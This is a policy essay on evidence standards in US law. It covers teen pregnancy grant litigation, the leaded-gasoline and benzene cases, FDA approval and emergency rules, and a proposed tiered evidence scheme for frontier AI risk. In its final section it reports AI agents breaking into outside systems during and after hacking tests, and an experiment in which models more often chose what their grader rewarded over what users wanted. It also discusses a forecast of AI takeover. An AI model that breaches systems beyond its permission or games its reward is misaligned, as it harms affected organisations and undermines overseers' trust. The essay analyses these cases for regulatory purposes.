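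Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued. On August 19, 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* that the new policy was probably arbitrary. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. According to a declaration filed by the plaintiffs, five of the seven articles cited in the announcements could not be found as cited, and two seemed not to exist. HHS offered little defense of the policy's substance, saying the emergency schedule made a full discussion impossible.

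Cooper also thought that parts of the policy seemed to violate the spending law, though he did not decide those questions. No existing curriculum appeared to center on body literacy, so a grantee could not replicate one, and the separate $35 million suggested that Congress had not meant the larger sum for abstinence alone. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling and asked both sides to propose a schedule by September 1.

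The judge did not restore the canceled grants. Under the Tucker Act, claims based on a contract with the government belong in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and judges disagree about whether grants like these are contracts. King County, Washington, warned that without the money, it would largely waste three years of work on a study that might have added a new program to the proven list.

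In the opinion, Cooper wrote that the program "seems to be working", citing the sharp fall in teen pregnancy since 2010. That before-and-after comparison could not qualify for any evidence tier. The department's own replication trials, which had mixed results, are much better evidence.

### How much each kind of rule can bear

| Where the rule is written | Example | Who can change it | What happened |
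|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent statute | ESSA's four tiers | Congress | Unchanged since 2015, but weakly checked |
| Appropriations act | "Proven effective through rigorous evaluation" | Congress, each year | Courts blocked the 2018 competition for proven programs |
| Regulation | HHS rules on ending a grant | The agency, usually after public comment | Saved grants in 2018 |
| Guidance or agency practice | The July 2025 notice; HHS's review of teen pregnancy research | The agency, at any time | A court threw out the notice; HHS apparently dropped the review |

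An appropriations act is as binding as any other law while it is in force, but Congress has to repeat its conditions every year. Even a short condition can determine whether a court will review an agency's decision. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court would not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program it had paid for from a lump sum, because the spending law did not mention the program. The teen pregnancy law does give judges a standard for reviewing a decision. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland described the program's funding as "not an unrestricted sum of money" in *Healthy Teen Network v. Alex M. Azar II*.

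A regulation binds the agency that wrote it until the agency changes it, but it can also help an administration change course. In 2018, grant regulations protected teen pregnancy prevention grantees. In 2026, HHS justified its grant cancellations with a government-wide rule on awards that no longer serve "program goals or agency priorities". The Education Department used ESSA's looser evidence test in its 2025 Education Innovation and Research (EIR) competitions despite the stricter test in 34 CFR 77.1.

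Guidance is the weakest way to enforce evidence requirements because an agency can withdraw it on its own. But an agency can't avoid court review by calling a command "guidance". Judge Howell treated the July 2025 notice as binding because the agency used it to tell grantees what to do and threaten to end their funding.

The duty to give reasons is separate from the evidence rule, and it is limited because an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better. HHS lost in 2018, 2025 and 2026 largely because it explained so little, and a more careful department could write a better explanation. But no explanation would free the department from the appropriations law's requirement to replicate a proven program. That requirement is therefore the stronger protection, although it covers only the money reserved for proven programs.

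These protections also depend on someone having a reason to sue, as a grantee that loses its funding clearly does. But when a district spends improvement money on a poorly tested program, the students who lose out may never know, and a rival vendor might struggle to show that it would have won the sale. ESSA's tiers therefore rely much more on officials to check compliance.

### When the reviewers are gone

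An evidence tier can remain in law without anyone to apply it, as in the 2026 teen pregnancy prevention grant competition. Congress still reserves money for proven programs, but the spending law does not specify who reviews the evidence. HHS's announcement for those programs did not mention the department's standing review of the research, and it gave bonus points to applicants without a current teen pregnancy prevention grant.

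The Education Department lost much of its ability to review and produce evidence in early 2025. In February the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting unit, announced the cancellation of 89 contracts worth $881 million, most of them for work at the Institute of Education Sciences. The savings were smaller because the department had already spent some of the money. In March the department said it would shrink from 4,133 employees to about 2,183. By press counts at the time, the institute lost about 90 percent of its staff.

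Education Secretary Linda McMahon said the layoffs would make the department more efficient and direct resources to students, parents and teachers. Research associations sued, arguing that Congress had required much of the institute's work. In June 2025 Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order the canceled work restored while the cases before him continued. He did not think a court should revive large parts of the institute and supervise its daily compliance. Courts are better suited to reviewing a single decision, such as the teen pregnancy notice, than the gradual or general decline of an office.

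The What Works Clearinghouse survived in a reduced form. In June 2025, the department told a court that it would restore the contract for running the website, but not the contracts for producing new content. The existing ratings are still useful, and the regulation still relies on them. But without new reviews, the collection will increasingly favor older programs and won't include new trials that contradict old ones. In the 2025 EIR competitions, department staff or outside reviewers could check the evidence themselves. This lets grantmaking continue, but it doesn't give school districts a public rating to consult.

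In March 2025, HHS also announced a reorganization that it said would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000 and save $1.8 billion a year. The plan would merge its central planning and evaluation office with its health services research agency. Its children's agency, the Administration for Children and Families, has its own planning and evaluation office and runs the Family First clearinghouse. That clearinghouse was still issuing ratings in February 2026, when it approved the three opioid addiction drugs. Congress required HHS to have a clearinghouse for Family First, so the department could not lawfully drop it as quietly as it seems to have dropped the teen pregnancy review. But the law sets no minimum number of reviewers.

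The Evidence Act has a similar gap. It requires agencies to have evaluation officers but does not guarantee them staff or a budget, so an agency can fill the post and publish its list of questions with almost nobody to answer them. The 2025 guidance on yearly performance reviews also left these officers out.

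## Evidence standards for harms that have not happened yet

Evidence tiers are used to judge whether a program works, but regulators often have to decide whether something will cause harm, sometimes before anyone has been hurt. Federal law has several standards for that decision. Two come from court cases about leaded gasoline and benzene and govern when an agency may restrict something already in use. Two others, for new drugs and for medical emergencies, govern when a company may sell something new.

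### Leaded gasoline and the word "endanger"

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 to make engines run better. By the 1970s cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Lead was known to be poisonous at high doses, but nobody had shown that exhaust alone was making people ill. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA found that leaded gasoline posed "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

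The manufacturers sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit ruled against them, five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes without damage, so a law about danger allows an agency to act before harm occurs.

One company argued that the harm must at least be probable. The court rejected this too, because danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity. A small chance of a grave harm can therefore justify a rule, as can a large chance of a lesser one. Wright relied on a 1975 case in which another appeals court had ordered a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior. The order rested only on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that drinking the waste caused cancer. Because the risk was remote,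 that court gave the company a reasonable time to stop.

The EPA could not have produced the kind of study that the higher evidence tiers require:

- Everyone breathed the lead, so there was no unexposed group to compare.
- People also took in lead from food and old paint.
- Emissions had been at that level for 20 years at most, and the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear.
- Deliberately exposing people to more lead would have been unethical.

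The EPA instead combined animal experiments, population studies and laboratory work with volunteers. The court allowed the agency to draw conclusions from trends, projections based on imperfect data, and "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts". The agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to consider all the available evidence and explain its reasoning. The EPA still had the burden of proof, but the burden was light.

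The ruling depends on the wording of one section of the law. Elsewhere in the same act, the EPA had to find an actual "adverse effect" before listing a pollutant for national air standards. The court thought this stricter test reasonable because a listing is more disruptive, forcing every state to write and carry out a cleanup plan. In 1977 Congress rewrote the lead provision in openly precautionary terms, so that the EPA may act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

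That change also protects the result in *Ethyl* from the effect of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws. The *Ethyl* court said it owed "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute, but it also found that reading correct on its own merits.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on workers' exposure to toxic substances. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Studies had shown that benzene caused leukemia at much higher levels, but the evidence at 10 parts per million or below was limited. One company study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA instead relied on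 a general policy of assuming that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as employers could manage.

The Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) struck down OSHA's benzene limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a "safe" workplace need not be risk-free, since people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce. By OSHA's figures, the rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

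Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not" to exist. OSHA would need to be more than half sure that the chance of death was high enough to matter, but it would not need to show that any particular worker would probably die. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

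OSHA might have met this test if it had tried. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about 1 worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of an insignificant one. OSHA rejected the estimate and offered no figure of its own. The Supreme Court expressed no view on whether the record could have supported a finding of significant risk.

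Stevens also wrote that OSHA need not wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty. It could rely on cautious assumptions backed by "a body of reputable scientific thought", even at the risk of protecting workers too much. It could also order medical monitoring of workers exposed below the limit and tighten the limit if problems appeared.

The justices voted 5–4 against the rule, but only Stevens and two others signed the part about the burden of proof. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relationship to benefits, and Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to OSHA. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust without requiring a comparison of costs and benefits, but OSHA still had to find a significant risk.

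When studies are lacking, requiring evidence of a significant risk can leave workers without the medical checks that would have supplied the data. A Justice Department brief describes a 1985 decision on cottonseed oil mills, where medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects similar to those of textile mill dust. They unanimously recommended medical checks for workers, partly to gather the missing evidence, but the Labor Department found too little evidence of a significant risk.

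Justice Stevens knew that a mistake could be fatal. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, a law review article, opens with his remark to a lawyer at oral argument: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

*Ethyl* and the benzene decision differ mainly because the statutes do. Both decisions put the burden on the agency and accept evidence that is still developing, but the benzene test requires more, including some idea of how large the risk is. Researchers can estimate that for a chemical by extrapolating from animals or heavily exposed workers, but it is much harder to estimate for a harm with no close precedent. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators may still act on such risks, a view that fits *Ethyl* better than the benzene opinion.

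### New drugs and the default of one trial

A drug company carries the burden of proof. According to *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, a 1970 court decision, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to refuse a drug since 1962 for "lack of substantial evidence" that it works. Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can also refuse a drug because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. Missing information therefore counts against the company, whereas in the benzene case it counted against the regulator.

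Drug trials serve the same purpose as trials in education research. For decades the FDA usually expected two, although a 1997 law let it accept one plus "confirmatory evidence".

That exception is becoming the default. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when both were senior FDA officials, and the agency issued draft guidance in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), explains that the confirmatory evidence can come from trials in a related disease, similar drugs, patient registries or research on how the drug works. It must be strong enough to substitute for a second trial. The public could comment until September 22, and once final, the guidance will replace the 1998 version.

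At the FDA's usual threshold, a useless drug passes one trial about 1 time in 40, and two in a row about 1 time in 1,600. As with school programs, the value of a single favorable trial depends on the share of candidates that work. If trials detect 90 percent of working drugs and half of the drugs tested work, about 97 percent of those that pass one trial work. If only a tenth of the drugs tested work, the figure is 80 percent.

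The draft accounts for this by warning that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, and by allowing a looser one when there is already good reason for confidence in the drug. Education law makes no such adjustment. The draft also treats a sound trial that found no effect, or harm, as a reason to doubt a favorable one, which ESSA does not. So even with a single-trial default, the FDA asks for more than ESSA's top tier does.

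Critics worry about how the FDA will use its discretion. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter about drug safety, wants consistent standards for all new products and accuses the agency of following "political, personal and scientific whims".

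The FDA has gone further for very rare diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance on treatments made for individual patients, whose diseases may affect too few people for an ordinary trial.

### Emergencies and the lower rung

In an emergency, the FDA can allow a product that has not met the approval standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify it, and a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. The FDA, acting for the secretary, must then conclude that:

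- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective"
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks
- no adequate, approved alternative is available

The FDA must consider all the scientific evidence, including controlled trials "if available". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote FDA guidance confirming that the "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than approval does.

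The standard for testing a drug in people is lower than either of these two. A company can begin a trial 30 days after sending the FDA its plan and safety information, unless the agency stops it, for example because of an "unreasonable risk" to the participants (U.S. Code). During the trial, only volunteers under supervision receive the drug. An emergency product can be used nationwide, but only while the declaration lasts. An approved drug can stay on the market indefinitely.

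Congress attached safeguards to the lower standard. As far as practicable, patients must learn that the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it, and the maker must keep records. The FDA must review each authorization periodically and can revoke it. After a year, it must tell the maker what obstacles to approval remain. These conditions resemble a working version of ESSA's lowest tier, in which a program can go ahead while someone studies it. Courts have little room to review these decisions, however, because the law commits them to "agency discretion".

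The Covid-19 pandemic tested the FDA's tiered evidence standards. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) reports that the agency issued an unprecedented number of authorizations in 18 months. It authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in March 2020 and revoked the authorization that June after trials suggested that the drug did not help. The drug had reached patients on weak evidence, but the FDA corrected the mistake in less than three months.

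### Who pays for a mistake

When nobody knows whether something is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If OSHA can't justify a stricter limit on benzene, workers can still be exposed up to the old limit, whereas patients can't get a new drug until its maker has made the case for it.

| Standard | Who must prove what | Cost of too much caution | Cost of too little | Must the evidence come from past events? |
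|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Endanger" (*Ethyl*) | The EPA, that there is a significant risk, on suggestive evidence | Refiners and drivers pay for a change that wasn't needed | Children absorb more lead | No. Theory and projections count |
| Significant risk (benzene) | OSHA, that such a risk is more likely than not | Employers spend heavily for little benefit | Workers die of leukemia | No deaths at the current limit are needed, but data on similar exposures help greatly |
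| Drug approval | The company, that the drug works and is safe | Patients wait for a useful drug | Patients take a useless or harmful one | Yes, from completed trials |
| Emergency use | The company supplies the evidence, and the FDA must find that the product may work | People die while a useful product waits | Many people briefly use a bad product | Some evidence on the product, but the emergency can be one that has not happened |

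Regulating too strictly and regulating too loosely usually harm different people. An unnecessary OSHA rule would have cost employers money, while the lack of a needed one would have harmed their workers. Drug approval is unusual because patients bear much of the harm from either mistake. This helps explain why a drug can be approved with less proof in an emergency, when waiting becomes more dangerous for the patients who would take it.

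### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which covers how federal agencies produce and use research. It lists nine qualities of good science, including reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Despite its name, it does not rank study designs or require randomized trials. When agencies use science in decisions, they must document uncertainties and weigh all the relevant evidence by its quality.

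The order also tells agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios unless the law requires it or they are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. Its examples are a climate scenario that assumes more coal use by 2100 than estimated recoverable reserves would allow, and worst-case assumptions about whale deaths that federal officials had used to justify restrictions on Maine's lobster industry.

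Defenders have a reasonable case on both examples. Some climate scientists had objected to treating the high-coal scenario as the expected future, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against the government over the whale assumptions. A regulator that always assumes the worst can justify almost any rule. Stevens made the same complaint about OSHA's cancer policy.

Critics objected mainly to who would apply the order, which puts a senior appointee chosen by the agency's head in charge of handling alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political officials could use the language of good science to discard findings they disliked.

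The sentence on unlikely scenarios also fits poorly with *Ethyl*. It addresses how likely a scenario is but not how bad it would be, and under *Ethyl* a remote chance of very grave harm can justify action. The exception for cases where "the law requires" may not help, because *Ethyl* permits the EPA to act on suggestive evidence without requiring it to. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios is wide enough to cover a catastrophe, but it leaves the choice to the agency. An executive order can't raise the burden of proof Congress set, though it can make officials less willing to use the discretion Congress gave them.

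Agencies have so far responded to the order mostly by writing instructions and plans. The White House science office issued instructions in June 2025, and the National Institutes of Health, NASA and others published plans that August, largely about how they fund, review and share research. The EPA made a larger change in February 2026, when it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, but it relied mainly on a narrower reading of the Clean Air Act, not on the order's test for unlikely scenarios.

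The untraceable citations that plaintiffs reported in the 2026 teen pregnancy announcements would not meet the order's standards. But the order, like most executive orders, creates no rights that a court can enforce, so the plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act.

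## Drafting a tiered evidence standard for frontier AI risks

Some risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have far better evidence behind them than others. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have already broken into other organizations' systems. No AI takeover has happened, so people who fear one must argue from smaller signs. A tiered standard could sort such claims by their evidence and attach a duty to each tier, much as grant rules tie funding to the strength of the research on school programs. Neither Congress nor any of the states leading on AI safety appears to have enacted one.

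### US law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come from the states, mainly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by an advocate of independent testing, explains that these laws require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. These duties seem to depend on who the developer is, regardless of the evidence for a particular risk. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a similar Utah bill, which died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

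The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws generally. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

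The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in the House in July. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The bill has tiers, but they depend on the size of the developer.

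| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from models used inside the company |
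| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill comes closest to grading evidence in its emergency powers. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can restrict it for up to 45 days. A 90-day order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal requires a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A longer restriction therefore requires more proof, just as FDA approval requires more proof than emergency authorization. But the bill does not define "adequate" and has no step between an emergency order and the ordinary duties.

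The bill will probably change before a vote. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

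Other proposals are broader. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes a bill to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing program whose results would inform "evidence-based standards, regulatory options" and other rules. The bill does not specify how much evidence should lead to which rule.

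### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The argument over how much evidence AI rules need grew out of a California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That month 17 scholars, including Bommasani and Arora, published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

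This is a sliding scale, in which the more a rule commits people to, the better the evidence for it should be. Readers sometimes take it as a call to wait, but the scholars supported some steps right away, including more transparency about advanced models, laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities, and reporting of real-world misuse. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. They did not write the blueprint, though, or define "highly committal" or "high".

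By July 2025 most of the group had gone further, urging lawmakers to encourage testing before release, make the major companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also pointed out that fields count different things as evidence. For example, they said, health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses forecasts. They recommended drawing on the 2018 Evidence Act, though it places no duties on AI companies.

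Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made a sharper challenge in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include frontier model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

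The argument depends on the claim that, under current conditions, waiting will produce more evidence about some risks and very little about others. Companies hold much of the information about their models and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure.

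Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside a 2024 letter against SB 1047. They add that five of the 17 scholars had ties to AI businesses that the 2024 statement did not disclose. Most of those scholars signed the 2025 follow-up, which listed such ties.

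The comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but not that the demand is wrong in this case. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas there is no direct evidence about an AI takeover. The case for process rules can be made without the comparison, but only if the rules impose little burden. An outside risk assessment that a court can later read is more burdensome than registering a model, though Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps on their list.

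Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that government should depart from existing rules only once it understands the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His best evidence is the record of false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats.

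Casado cites the 17 scholars in support, but his test is stricter than theirs. They wanted transparency while research continued, whereas he would seemingly apply the marginal-risk test to any new rule. Nobody would then have to do the research that could satisfy it. Even the justice who struck down the benzene limit thought OSHA could order medical monitoring of workers while the danger was uncertain. Casado also described the discussion of marginal risk as mostly hypothetical, which was fairer in December 2024 than it is now, at least for hacking.

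Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but there is a dispute over who has to measure it and what happens in the meantime. One answer is the if-then commitment, a promise to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gave the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not extract the advice and terrorists could not steal the model. The essay argued for requiring companies to write and keep such commitments, but against putting particular triggers into law yet.

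### A drafting exercise

The following scheme is an exercise that uses tiers to fill in the blueprint the scholars left blank. No legislator has proposed it, and all its dollar figures are invented.

Suppose a risk has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a testing rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $100 million. If the rule costs $50 million, its expected benefit exceeds its cost as long as the chance of the loss is above 0.5 percent. The same calculation works for lighter and heavier duties.

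| Duty | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Value if the chance is 1 percent | Chance at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $2 million | 1 percent | $10 million | 0.2 percent |
| Testing | $50 million | 10 percent | $100 million | 0.5 percent |
| Safeguards | $500 million | 25 percent | $250 million | 2 percent |
| Binding limits | $10 billion | 50 percent | $500 million | 20 percent |

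With these numbers, reporting and testing are worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of harm, but safeguards and limits are not. A sliding scale makes sense because a cheap duty is justified even when the chance of harm is small and poorly known, while an expensive one needs evidence that the chance is substantial.

Testing can also be worth paying for even if the test itself prevents no harm. Suppose the chance of the loss is either 0.1 percent or 9.1 percent, and the lower figure is nine times as likely to be right. The average is still 1 percent, so a government that knows no more than this would not require the $500 million safeguards. A perfect test would show which figure is right. In the bad case, the safeguards would be worth about $2.3 billion, a gain of nearly $1.8 billion after their cost. The bad case has a one-in-ten chance, so the expected value of the test is almost $180 million.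 A less reliable test would be worth less, but the value of such information is a large part of the case that Casper and colleagues make for process rules.

The tiers could then look like this:

| Tier | Evidence required | Heaviest duty allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The harm, or a smaller version of it, has reached people or systems outside the developer, and someone other than the developer has confirmed it | Binding limits on the activity that caused it, until an outside verifier confirms a fix |
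| Demonstrated | A model has done the dangerous thing under controlled conditions, and outsiders can check the result | Safeguards before release |
| Indicated | An experiment shows a mechanism that could lead to the harm, but not the harm itself | Testing by every large developer, with published results |
| Argued | A written argument identifies the mechanism, the likely loss, and what observations would strengthen or weaken it | Reporting of those observations |

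Meeting a tier's evidence standard would allow the agency to impose a duty but would not require it to. The agency would still have to compare costs and benefits, because a well-documented but trivial harm would not justify a limit that costs $10 billion. Verifiers make a similar judgment under the FRONTIER Act, which defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the Act lets verifiers choose how to estimate the benefits and the risk, subject to the Commerce Department's approval.

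### Four claims and their grades

**Agents have breached outside systems.** This claim belongs in the observed tier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, a broader category than breaches (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, Fortune, October 2026). An agent also breached an Australian government health data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

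The government's acknowledgment provides the outside confirmation. Because the known damage is small, the limit should be narrow. For instance, a developer could be barred from running hacking tests until a verifier confirms that the test system cannot reach the internet. The grade would not apply to the larger claim that agents will cause a catastrophe.

The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, about three months later. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would only partly shorten such delays, because the report would go to the Commerce Department, not the victim. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, but it excludes incidents during "structured testing", so it might not have covered that breach.

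**Models can find serious cryptographic flaws.** Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, and the model found it in 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

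This single result is strong enough for the demonstrated tier because cryptographers can check an attack step by step, whereas one trial of a tutoring program can succeed by luck. The case is also fairly direct evidence of marginal risk, because human experts had already tried to break HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody was harmed, and finding the flaw early helped its future users. The safeguards should therefore let defenders use the model first. A developer might restrict the strongest hacking abilities to vetted researchers for some months and warn the operators of vulnerable systems before releasing the model widely.

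**Reinforcement learning can make models do what their grader rewards instead of what users or developers want.** Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers that score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward.

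The claim belongs in the indicated tier. The experiment shows a mechanism by which training could teach a model to please whoever scores it. But it covers one run of one company's model, without safety training, and the researchers had to instill the beliefs themselves. Released models may behave differently. Under the scheme, every large developer would run a similar test on its own models at several stages of training and publish the results. If independent teams found the same pattern in several companies' models after safety training, the claim would move up a tier.

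Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

This claim belongs in the argued tier because it rests on an expert's forecast rather than a study. Højmark and colleagues' result supports only the first step of the argument. The other steps, that models which please graders would try to take control and that they would succeed, have no comparable support. Someone grading the evidence should therefore rate each step separately and give the whole argument the rating of its weakest step. Otherwise a good experiment on the first step would raise the conclusion's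 rating.

Some researchers would reject the forecast even as an estimate. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who call such probabilities meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the calculation above only requires judging whether the chance is above or below a threshold, which is very low for reporting duties. Someone who rejects even that comparison still has to decide whether to require reports.

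### Problems the grant tiers ran into

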